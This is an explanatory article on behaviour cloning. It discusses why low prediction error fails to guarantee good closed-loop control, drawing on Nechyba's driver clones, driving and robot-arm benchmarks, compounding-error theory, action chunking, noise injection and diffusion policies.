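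Shuffling made the prediction test easy. Most test records came from within a few hundredths of a second of a training record, so the clone had in effect already seen the situation. On the test road, it had no training records that close to the situations it met.

### Similar predictions, different driving

All the clones were neural networks that started out linear, with each output a weighted sum of the inputs, and could then add nonlinear units one at a time. Nechyba trained one set with quickprop, a faster form of gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Training took thousands of passes through the data, and these networks ended up with 9 to 19 nonlinear units.

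He trained the other set with a variant of the Kalman filter, which updated its estimate of the network's weights after every record. These networks stayed linear and reached about the same error in less than one pass through the data. For the driver Groucho, the nonlinear network took about 11,000 passes and 12 added units to reach an error that the linear network came close to after a third of a pass.

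Nechyba presents driving results for four of the six men. He tested their clones on S-shaped curves with radii of 90 to 250 metres, at starting speeds of 20 to 100 miles per hour. The linear clones generally stayed on the road over a wider range of speeds and curves than the nonlinear ones. On the test road, which opens with an S-bend with a radius of about 120 metres, Harpo's nonlinear clone left the road in less than five seconds, while his linear clone completed all 20 kilometres.

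The two sets differed in training method as well as in the extra units. The method clearly mattered, because linear networks trained with quickprop could not control the car reliably either. Nonlinear units also did some harm. When Nechyba added a single one to Larry's Kalman-trained network, the pedal force began to jitter, with no real benefit.

### Weights that training could not separate

Nechyba traces the failures to inputs that are nearly copies of one another. A car's speed hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second, and neighbouring points on the road lie close together. Suppose a network steers by the car's deviation x in the present record and in the one before, with weights a and b:

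steering = a·x(now) + b·x(before)

= ½(a + b)·[x(now) + x(before)] + ½(a − b)·[x(now) − x(before)]

The sum of the weights, a + b, sets the response to the deviation x, and their difference, a − b, sets the response to how fast x is changing. If the car sways at 1 radian per second, x changes between records by at most 2 per cent of its largest value. The term multiplied by a + b then has about 10,000 times the power of the term multiplied by a − b. As a result, plain gradient descent learns a + b about 10,000 times faster than a − b, and a wrong value of a − b barely affects the prediction error.

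In the control loop, a − b can matter a great deal because it supplies the kind of anticipation that McRuer and Krendel's pilot needed for aircraft that responded with a lag. A clone with the right a + b but the wrong a − b could predict almost perfectly and still swing from side to side. This connection is an inference, because Nechyba discusses only how well the training converges. The Kalman method works better because it tracks how the weights feeding the same unit depend on one another, and so can correct them together.

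Nechyba also lengthened the history given to Harpo's clones from 5 records to 20, which raised the number of inputs from 45 to 120 and made them even more redundant. The linear clone remained stable, but quickprop produced no stable clone at any speed or curvature he tried. He concludes that any training method that ignores the dependencies among the inputs will fail in the same way, but a comparison of two methods can't establish that.

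### What the training data left out

Missing data may also have weakened the clones. Nechyba deleted every stretch in which a driver was off the road, along with the second before it, so that the clones would not learn dangerous habits. Harpo's run lost the most data of the four, because he had spent about 5 per cent of it, or roughly 36 seconds, off the road.

The cut removed bad examples, but it also removed what the driver did to get back onto the road, and perhaps the braking or hard steering he had used to try to stay on it. It may sometimes have kept the mistake and deleted the start of the correction. At Harpo's average speed, a car travels only 29 metres in a second, so a driver who enters a bend too fast may have made his mistake well before the deleted second begins. The remaining data still included near misses and the last part of each return, from the edge of the road towards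 the middle.

The deletions alone cannot explain why Harpo's nonlinear clone failed, because his linear clone learned from the same run. Nechyba reports no clones trained on the uncut data, so it is unclear whether removing the recoveries did more harm than keeping the mistakes would have done.

### Pedals that a smooth function cannot copy

The linear clones roughly matched the drivers' average speed and distance from the middle of the road, but they varied the force on the pedals gradually, whereas the drivers jumped between gas and brake.

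Nechyba argues that no continuous function could do much better. He reduced the 50 numbers in each of Groucho's inputs to the two combinations that captured most of the variation, and plotted them. The moments when Groucho switched pedals were mixed in with the far more numerous moments when he did not. Almost identical situations could therefore lead to opposite actions, but a continuous function gives nearly the same output for nearly the same input.

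Suppose that in a certain situation Groucho keeps applying 3,000 newtons of gas 95 times out of 100 and switches to 200 newtons of braking the other five times. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 2,840 newtons of gas, so a clone that outputs it eases off slightly and never brakes. This argument assumes that nothing in the inputs reveals when Groucho will switch. A two-dimensional plot cannot prove that, because points that overlap in it may be far apart in the other 48 dimensions.

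Nechyba's alternative uses the linear network for steering and chooses pedal actions at random. At each step, the driver can hold the current pedal steady, press harder, ease off or switch to the other pedal. The program groups the recorded situations into 512 typical ones and estimates how likely the driver was to take each action in each situation. The clone finds the typical situation closest to its own and draws an action according to that situation's probabilities.

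The exact moment of a switch is now random, but only within limits. If the chance of switching is p at each step, the chance that the clone has switched after m steps is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.05 and 50 steps a second, this comes to 72 per cent after half a second and 92 per cent after one second. On one sample curve, the clones first braked 0.25 to 1 second earlier or later than the drivers. They made up for it later in the curve, and their times were within 2.5 per cent of the drivers'.

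A late switch could still put the car off the road, so Nechyba made easing off or braking slightly more likely than in the recordings. He also made the clone accelerate whenever its speed fell below a minimum, because a stopped car could otherwise sit for a long time with its brake on. Even with these changes, the new clones ran off the road more often than the linear ones.

Such a clone would also have a higher prediction error than one that always output the average. If it reproduced the driver's probabilities exactly but made its random choices independently of his, its mean squared error would be twice as high.

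### Comparing runs instead of predictions

Nechyba gives two examples of why prediction error cannot validate a clone. One is a simple system whose next output depends on its last two outputs and an input x:

u(next) = 0.75·u(now) + 0.24·u(before) + x

Two models have exactly the same error on Nechyba's six training examples. The first, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.23, behaves almost exactly like the system, and disturbances shrink by about 0.8 per cent per step. In the second, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.25, disturbances grow by 0.8 per cent per step and are about eleven times as large after 300 steps.

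In the other example, Groucho only steered, while a constant push on the gas kept the car at about 40 miles per hour. One linear model received the road ahead, and another received only his last three steering angles. The second model's error was less than a tenth of the first's because it had learned that each steering angle is nearly the same as the last, but only the first model stayed on the road. Nechyba described the second model's mistake as confusing causation with correlation, two decades before de Haan and colleagues studied it as causal confusion.

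His own test compares what the driver and the clone do when each is in control, an approach that Nechyba and Xu (1997), in *Human Control Strategy*, had already proposed. A program divides each run into overlapping windows of about a third of a second. It then assigns each window one of 128 symbols according to how the car's motion and the controls vary within it. Next, it fits a hidden Markov model to each sequence of symbols. Such a model moves at random between unseen states, and each state produces the symbols with its own probabilities. The similarity of two runs is

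σ = √[(P₁₂ · P₂₁) / (P₁₁ · P₂₂)]

where P₁₂ is the typical probability per symbol that the model of run 2 gives to run 1, and likewise for the others. If each model gives its own run a probability of 0.2 and the other run 0.1, the similarity is 0.5. Identical runs score 1.

Nechyba first tried the measure on people. It matched all 36 test runs to the right driver, while a standard statistical classifier got 9 of them wrong. It also correctly matched the outward and return trips of seven people who drove a real minivan between Pittsburgh and Grove City, Pennsylvania. He then compared each clone's run on the test road with its driver's recording.

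| Driver | Nonlinear clone | Linear clone | Clone with random pedal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry | 0.100 | 0.161 | 0.450 |
| Moe | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.555 |
| Groucho | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.457 |
| Harpo | 0 (unstable) | 0.003 | 0.578 |

For these drivers, two runs by the same person had a similarity between 0.60 and 0.86, so even the best clones matched their driver somewhat less closely than another run by that driver would. Each clone with random pedal choices still resembled its own driver more than any of the other three. When Nechyba made the pedal choices depend only on the driver's overall habits and not on the situation, the similarity fell below 0.05, so the clones had learned more than how often to switch pedals.

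The measure assesses driving style rather than safety. Harpo's linear clone drove the whole road but scored only 0.003, while the clones with the highest scores left the road more often. Nechyba therefore recommends the continuous models as a starting point for controlling a real vehicle, and the random ones for games and simulations that need lifelike drivers. The measure also doesn't reduce the need for test driving, because the clone has to drive before anyone can compare the runs.

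### Prediction error in current driving benchmarks

Researchers still use prediction error to compare clones because running them takes far longer. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving models that had been scored both on recordings and in a simulator. For seven models, they compared the distance between the predicted and recorded paths with the driving score in the simulator. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where a reliable error measure would give a value near −1. However, the seven results they list give about −0.14, and leaving out the model with the largest error makes the correlation positive. UniAD, the model with the smallest error, had the second-worst driving score.

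*DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar pattern among five models. The model with the largest prediction error drove worst, but the one with the smallest did not drive best. Prediction error seems more useful for identifying a very bad model than for choosing the best of several good ones.

Prediction loss is a more useful guide to driving performance within a single family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the self-driving company Waymo, which found that prediction loss and failures in closed-loop driving followed a power law as researchers gave one architecture more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across architectures.

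Scores based on the consequences of a prediction also do better. NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded traffic, checks whether a car following the predicted four-second path would hit something, leave the drivable area or make too little progress. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and driving performance in the simulator. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. The cautious model SafeDrive ranked third on recordings but fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The sample is small, and the models differ in their sensors and training data.

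*iPad* (2025) offers some support from 20 saved versions of a driving model. As driving performance improved, progress again rose but the collision scores got worse, possibly because the recorded traffic could not react to the car.

A related method turns predicted steering and pedal commands into a path before measuring the error. In *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026), these path errors correlated better with closed-loop success than errors in the separate commands did, probably because steering errors in the same direction add up. At 20 metres per second, turning half a degree per second too far left moves the car about 1.4 metres sideways in four seconds. Errors of the same size that alternate rapidly between left and right almost cancel out, but *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM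 Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that predictions that jump about can destabilise the controls.

### Robot arms that never started

The mismatch can be even larger on real robots. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Mandlekar and colleagues that the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best version. To investigate why, Cowling analysed 930 trials in which a low-cost arm tried to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy learned the task from 12 to 200 demonstrations, and Cowling measured their errors on 25 other demonstrations.

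Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but only about as much as would be expected from the number of demonstrations alone. Between kinds, policies with larger errors generally did better, with a rank correlation between error and success of +0.90 at 200 demonstrations. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored the policies over different lengths of time, and errors grow further into the future.

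The policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96 per cent of its trials, the arm never left its resting position. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not detect this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Many demonstrations also began with an idle moment, when holding still was the correct prediction and so lowered the error. Cutting those moments from the training data raised success from 5 to 49 per cent in matched comparisons, but this improvement did not show up in the prediction errors.

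Prediction error was a much better guide to success in trials where the arm started moving. For the pretrained policy SmolVLA, the rank correlation between error and success in those trials was −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and another pretrained policy, π0.5, had nearly equal errors over the same length of time. SmolVLA succeeded in 71 per cent of the trials in which the arm moved, but in only 38 per cent of all trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 73 per cent by either count. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors that differed by only about 1 per cent, but they started moving the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

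These results come from one task and one arm, and the light was dimmer than in the demonstrations, which probably made starting harder. Cowling proposes a low-effort test for this failure, but it has not been tried yet. The test would feed each policy the opening frames of a demonstration, while the arm is at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within the first second.

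## How small copying errors grow

Nechyba's two example models had the same prediction error, but only one of them was stable. Since 2010, researchers have tried to prove how far a clone can depart from the expert when its error on the recordings is small. Their results range from no growth in error over a long run to errors that double at every step, depending on the system and what the demonstrations contain.

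### Two clones of one expert

Take a system whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be, and let u be the control action:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t)

Without a correction, the deviation x grows by 20 per cent at each step. The expert applies the correction u = −0.7x, which halves the deviation at each step because 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x.

One clone copies the expert except for a constant error ε in each action. Its deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ε and settles at 2ε. A second clone has learned a gain of −0.1 instead of the expert's −0.7. Its deviation follows x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t), so any initial deviation grows by a factor of about 117 in 50 steps.

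The unstable clone can easily have the smaller prediction error. If the expert holds x to about 0.01, the unstable clone's actions on the recordings differ from the expert's by about 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The stable clone's error of ε = 0.05 is about eight times larger, but that clone still stays within about 0.1 of the target.

Any gain between −2.2 and −0.2 keeps this system stable, so a clone needs only a rough idea of the expert's gain. The recordings may not provide even that, because the gain has no visible effect unless x moves. For a straight-line fit, the standard error of the estimated gain is about

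σ / (s·√n)

where σ is the typical error in the recorded actions, s is the typical size of the deviations and n is the number of records. Suppose the recording instrument has an error of σ = 0.1 that never reaches the system itself, and n is 400. If the expert keeps deviations to s = 0.01, the standard error is 0.5, which is exactly the distance from the expert's gain to the edge of stability. About one clone in six would then be unstable. If deviations are ten times larger, the standard error is 0.05 and the edge of stability is ten standard errors away. The arithmetic bears out the remark by Sammut and colleagues that "good pilots are bad" for training an autopilot. The steady expert would need 100 times as many records to teach the gain equally well.

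### Mistakes among discrete choices

The first general bounds apply to clones that choose from a list of actions, such as left or right. Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, and each step of a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps the clone's total penalty is, on average, at most T²ε higher than the expert's. The clone and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during the run is at most Tε. A disagreement can raise the penalty by at most 1 on each of the T steps, so the average increase is at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

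*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound, using an example by Kääriäinen that amounts to predicting a two-valued sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. If a program works from its own previous answers, one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 items, such a program makes about 4.7 mistakes per sequence on average, compared with 0.1 for a program that always receives the correct previous item.

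One remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a clone on recordings of the expert. The clone then takes control, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. A new clone learns from all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds, the expert may take control some of the time, because they would otherwise label situations that only a poor clone reaches.

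For the guarantee, let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let R be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

R·T·ε

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the clone hands over to the expert after t steps with one in which it hands over a step earlier. The two runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t, so their expected costs differ by at most R times the chance that the clone's action is wrong. Adding up these differences over all T steps bounds the difference in expected cost between a run flown entirely by the expert and one flown entirely by the clone.

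If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, R is a small constant and the penalty grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, R can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. DAgger also needs enough rounds, roughly in proportion to R·T, and a policy that can match the expert in all the situations collected. Averaged over the rounds, the training method has to do nearly as well as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. These conditions guarantee that at least one of DAgger's clones has a low error in the situations that clone creates.

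DAgger is demanding for a human expert. Bratko's students could balance the pole but could not write down how, and a pilot may likewise struggle to name the right stick position for a paused recording. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the human take over when the clone gets into trouble, much as Shiraz's trainers did. Labels are much easier to get when the expert is a program. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that, on tasks where the clone sees only part of the state and nothing happens at random, DAgger did best every time and learned faster than reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

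In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that even plain behaviour cloning may pay little or nothing for the length of a run. Their clones train with log-loss, which penalises a clone by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, these penalties measure how probable the clone makes the expert's whole sequence of actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the resulting bounds for n demonstrations as, up to constants,

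T · log|Π| / n for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation

T · √(log|Π| / n) for an expert who acts partly at random

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the expert's own. A run can cost at most T in total, so the penalty as a share of that maximum does not depend on length. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the first bound is about 1.4 per cent of the maximum for runs of 100 steps and for runs of 10,000.

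If the expert is consistent, a clone that agrees with it at every step of 1,000 complete runs will probably agree throughout nearly all new runs, and in those runs it does exactly what the expert would have done. This does not contradict the T²ε bound. If 1.4 per cent of runs contain a single disagreement, the error rate per step is ε = 0.014/T, so T²ε is 0.014T.

### Steering angles never match exactly

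These arguments count an action as right only if it is identical to the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this standard is useless for steering. In their example, a program that learns a curve from n exact points can come within about 1/n of the curve but almost never matches it exactly, so this standard counts the program as wrong almost everywhere. Dividing the steering range into steps makes exact matches possible, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyses clones of this kind. But Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially during a run.

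The main theorem concerns systems whose conditions seem favorable to cloning. Each system is stable without feedback, which means two runs with different starts converge exponentially, and the effect of a wrong action fades in the same way. It is equally stable under the expert's control. The system and the expert are smooth, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the recordings contain no noise. The learner has n recorded runs, but no description of the system and no chance to experiment.

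The clone must also be "simple", meaning that its average action is a smooth function of the present state and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Most of the clones described earlier that output a number, such as Nechyba's steering networks, fit this description if their recent observations count as part of the state.

Even under these conditions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems that defeats every method of producing simple clones. For at least one problem in the family, the expected extra cost is at least

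constant × min(1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(M·L²))

Here ε_n is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's recordings, L limits how steeply the clone's action may change with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope may change. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps and exceeds 130 after 100 steps. If ε_n falls as 1/n, every 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed to keep the same guarantee. The probability that the error grows this way does not shrink as runs get longer, so the growth is not limited to a few rare runs.

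The theorem applies to any method that learns only from the recordings and produces a simple clone, including methods that use the costs of the recorded actions or try to infer the expert's goals.

### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof centers on two systems that need opposite corrections. Each has two state variables, p and q, and two control actions, u and v. For one convenient choice of the construction's free parameter, the systems are as follows.

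| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both systems settle on their own. In both, the expert brings p to zero in one step and shrinks q to a fifth of its size. If every demonstration starts with p at zero, both experts use u = −0.6q and v = 0, p stays at zero, and the two systems produce identical recordings.

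A clone can learn the response to q from these recordings, but not the response to p. If it uses u = a·p − 0.6q, where a is a guess, the next p is (1.4 + a)·p in system 1 and (a − 0.9)·p in system 2. System 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes deviations in p grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, or nearly 1,100-fold in 50 steps.

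A clone can destabilise a system that is stable by itself. In system 1, p would grow by 40 per cent a step if q did not pull it back. The expert's −0.6q cancels that pull, and the expert's −1.4p stops p from growing instead. A clone that learns only the response to q cancels the pull without replacing it, so p grows. A clone that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not be imitating the expert.

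The deviation can grow only once something moves p away from zero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated smooth curve and brings the system exactly to zero. The clone can learn this curve only to within about ε_n, so it lands slightly off zero, and the deviation then grows. Because the clone is smooth, it behaves almost like a straight-line rule near zero, so the argument about a single number a applies. A clone could avoid the growth by departing from −0.6q, but its error would then be at least the second term in the bound.

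A designer who knew the system could rule out every clone that destabilises it. A model fitted to the recordings, like the aircraft model Suc and colleagues used, would not be enough here, because the recordings contain no information about how p responds.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on the full construction. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell, but its deviations when controlling the system grew. Over a long run, random actions did better than any learned policy because the system damped their effects. Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps, deviated less than ordinary cloning. Executing four or eight predicted actions before observing the system again reduced the deviations further, and they no longer grew exponentially. The simulations confirm that ordinary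 training runs into the problem, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems, because the simulated system was designed to make clones fail.

### Escaping the theorem

An even smaller example shows that a clone with a fixed gain cannot always keep errors from growing. Let x(t+1) be either 1.2·x(t) + u or −1.2·x(t) + u, where the clone isn't given the sign. If the clone sets u = k·x(t) with a fixed k, each step multiplies deviations by k + 1.2 in the first case and by k − 1.2 in the second. At least one of these factors always has an absolute value of 1.2 or more, so in that case deviations grow by at least 20% per step.

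A clone that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps whatever the sign, because one of the actions cancels the deviation. A clone with a memory can infer the sign from how x responded to its last action, which resembles what Mulder and colleagues propose for an expert whose aircraft suddenly changes. Choosing randomly between the two actions also works most of the time. Each step has an even chance of bringing x to zero and otherwise multiplies it by 2.4. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 is still off target, but in that run the deviation is more than 6,000 times its original size.

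Similar tricks work on the two-system construction, so the main theorem need not hold for clones that use memory, abrupt changes or randomness that depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result for a broad class of clones with state-dependent randomness. The error of these clones either grows exponentially with the run's length or falls more slowly with extra data than their error on the recordings does.

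Simchowitz and colleagues construct a second family of systems, which are unstable without feedback. In this family, the extra cost is at least a constant times min(2^T·ε_n, 1) for every learner that has only the expert's recordings, even if its clones use memory and randomness. The expert keeps these systems perfectly under control, but the recordings do not contain enough information for a learner to do the same. The proof needs a state with many variables, about 43 for a run of 100 steps, so it does not cover the system with a single x and an unknown sign.

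Ordinary cloning with a smooth policy avoids the problem in both kinds of system if the expert's states are spread out smoothly at every step. This holds even when the system is unstable by itself, provided the expert stabilises it. The factor that multiplies the clone's error then grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. A smooth clone that agrees with the expert throughout a region must also have nearly the right slope there, which means nearly the right gain. In the two-system example, even a small spread in p would show whether the expert responds with −1.4p or 0.9p.

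### Why looking less often can help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues, July 2025) analyses two remedies that roboticists already used. The first is action chunking, in which a clone predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again.

The two-system example shows how acting in chunks can stabilise even a badly mistaken clone. The clone controls system 1 but has learned the expert's law for system 2, along with a model of system 2. If it looks at every step, it multiplies p by 2.3 each time. Suppose instead that it looks once, simulates system 2 to work out its next 20 actions, and carries them out without looking again. The first action is as wrong as before, and p climbs to about three times its original size. But the later actions do not respond to the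 growing error, so system 1, which is stable on its own, brings p back down. By the end of the chunk, p has fallen to 38 per cent of its original size, and the next chunk shrinks it again. In this example, chunks must be at least 15 actions long for this to work.

Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for systems that are stable without feedback. They assume that the clone's actions do not change too steeply with the state and that the clone would be stable in the system its predictions imply, even if that system differs greatly from the real one. If the chunks are long enough, the clone's error over a whole run is at most a constant times its error on the expert's recordings, however long the run lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The clone must carry out the chunk to get this protection, since predicting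 a long sequence and using only its first action does not provide it.

Chunking affects a control loop differently from the extra delay in the pilot studies. A delayed controller keeps responding to old errors, which uses up phase margin and makes the loop oscillate. During a long chunk, the controller doesn't respond to new errors at all, which is safe only if errors shrink without correction. In the system x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), an uncorrected error would grow 38-fold over a 20-step chunk.

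Their experiments included both kinds of system. In Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm must fit parts together precisely, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions the clone predicted made much less difference. Robot arms often suit chunking because a built-in controller moves the hand to the commanded position and holds it there, so a wrong command leads to a wrong position instead of a runaway movement. In this they resemble McRuer and Krendel's aircraft whose angle follows the stick. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

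### Adding noise to the demonstrations

When a system is unstable without feedback, the clone can't afford to look less often, so the demonstrations have to improve. The second remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse adds random noise to the expert's actions on their way to the system but records the actions the expert intended. Some demonstrations receive this noise and the rest stay clean. If the expert stabilises the system and everything is smooth, the clone's squared error over a run is at most about

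constant × (T / σᵤ²) × the clone's squared error on the mixed demonstrations

where σᵤ is the size of the noise, which must not exceed a limit set by the smoothness of the system. A sharper version, under a mild extra condition, attaches the factor T only to a term that shrinks faster than the rest as the clone improves. With enough data, the length of the run then hardly matters.

Adding noise works because the noise enters the system through the same controls as the clone's errors. It therefore pushes the system in the same directions as those errors will, and produces the most data in the directions where disturbances grow most. Where the noise has almost no effect, the clone's errors have little effect too.

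In the single-x example, suppose the experimenter adds noise of 0.1 to the steady expert's actions. The typical deviation rises from 0.01 to about 0.12, and the standard error of the estimated gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. An error of the same size in the recording instrument only made the gain harder to estimate. The added noise serves much the same purpose as the pilot modellers' test signal.

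Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the HalfCheetah clones. Clean demonstrations matter too, because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system, and a clone trained only on noisy runs learns about a slightly wrong path. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some problems, training only on noisy runs leaves an error proportional to σᵤ⁴ that no learning method can remove.

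The noisy demonstrations were collected in a single round, before any clone had taken control. On HalfCheetah, they worked about as well as DAgger and as DART, which shapes the noise to match the clone's errors. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse, partly because early clones performed so badly that their runs were of little use. This weakens the case for asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes, at least when adding noise to the demonstrations is acceptable.

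The experts in these experiments were trained programs, which respond to a disturbance the same way every time. A person whose controls suddenly seem unreliable might tense their arms or make smaller corrections, so adding noise could change the skill it was meant to reveal. Zhang and colleagues concede that random noise may not suit highly dexterous work.

### What diffusion policies do differently

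A theorem that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially doesn't show that this is why chunking helps real clones. The same caution applies to diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies. The usual argument for them was that people perform a task in several ways, and a clone trained to output a single best guess would average them, as a continuous clone of Groucho would average gas and braking.

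Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They compared flow policies with clones that predict a single action, using the same network designs for both. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow policies were clearly better only on a few that require high precision. Even in situations with two equally good options, the flow policies' actions formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 of their possible actions lowered the success rate on Tool Hang only from 80 to 76 per cent, though it should have ruined performance if the policies had learned several distinct options.

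Flow policies also kept an advantage on Tool Hang, 72 to 64 per cent, when the demonstrations came from an expert that always acted the same way in the same situation. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to training the network to produce its action in several steps, each with its own correct answer, and to adding noise between the steps during training. A policy with only two steps and no randomness when it was run nearly matched the flow policies. According to Pan and colleagues, this training makes the network more likely to output a plausible action in an unfamiliar situation, even when its error on familiar ones is no lower.

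These results agree with Simchowitz and colleagues' suggestion that diffusion policies may help even when there is only one way to do the task. But they are evidence against randomness as the reason, because switching it off barely changed the flow policies' success. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) also finds that trained policies often settle on one option per situation, and traces this to how researchers construct the training data. It focuses on programs that search among many candidate actions, which work less well when the candidates lack variety.

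### Rival explanations for action chunking

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether making fewer decisions helps a clone. They compared chunking with delayed clones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tested a clone that picks its delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated robot tasks.

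| Tasks | One action, latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking, partly because of how the demonstrators behaved. Across Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the latest one did. Sammut and colleagues similarly gave their flight clones a delay of one to three seconds. The demonstrators also paused for several steps at the handle when opening a drawer, and a clone that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has already waited.

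Old observations also slow the growth of errors. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the system passes on a deviation at no more than its full size, and that the clone's action changes by no more than the state does. A clone that looks at every step can then double a deviation each time, for a factor of up to 2^T. If the clone instead responds for k steps to a single old observation, each step adds at most the original deviation again, so the total is k + 1 times as large after k steps. Over a run, the factor is

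(k + 1)^(T/k)

With T = 100 and k = 50, this bound is about 2,600, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^T. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for chunks and for fixed delays. They explain that an earlier observation contains less accumulated error, so it is closer to what the clone saw in training. For arms that go directly to a commanded position, they find much slower growth, of order T² without chunking and T²/k with it.

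Delay explains only part of chunking's advantage, because chunking did much better than a fixed delay on Tool Hang. Random delays recovered most of the difference. A chunked clone learns to predict each action from many earlier moments. Lazzati and colleagues argue that using all of these predictions makes the clone more reliable, as averaging separately trained models often does.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit of executing actions in chunks to the demonstrators' memory, which the clone cannot see. In a simulated task of attaching a table leg, they replaced human demonstrators with a program whose actions depended only on what the clone could see. Clones of this program did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses and hidden plans to the program, its clones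 again needed chunks. The same contrast between human and programmed demonstrators appeared in three other simulated tasks.

They also tested compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even clones of the memoryless program did best with chunks of four actions. With 200 or more, neither extra data nor three rounds of HG-DAgger changed the best chunk length much. A longer history made more difference. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden memory, clones that saw 12 to 20 recent frames and looked again within four actions succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time. The best clones that saw two frames needed chunks of six actions to reach 90.6 per cent.

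Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even though their expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues dispute this result, suggesting that the training set was too small or that the choice of demonstrations introduced a hidden dependence on the past. The expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only its successes may have made its recorded behaviour depend on more than the present state. Zeng and colleagues did not test either hypothesis on the original data.

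Lazzati and colleagues, however, found little connection across the Libero-90 tasks between how much a delay helped predict the demonstrator and how much chunking improved success. Much of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, fewer than the number at which compounding error still mattered in the table-leg experiment. Zeng and colleagues have stronger evidence about cause because they changed only the demonstrator, but they compared the demonstrator's effect with that of compounding error on only one task.

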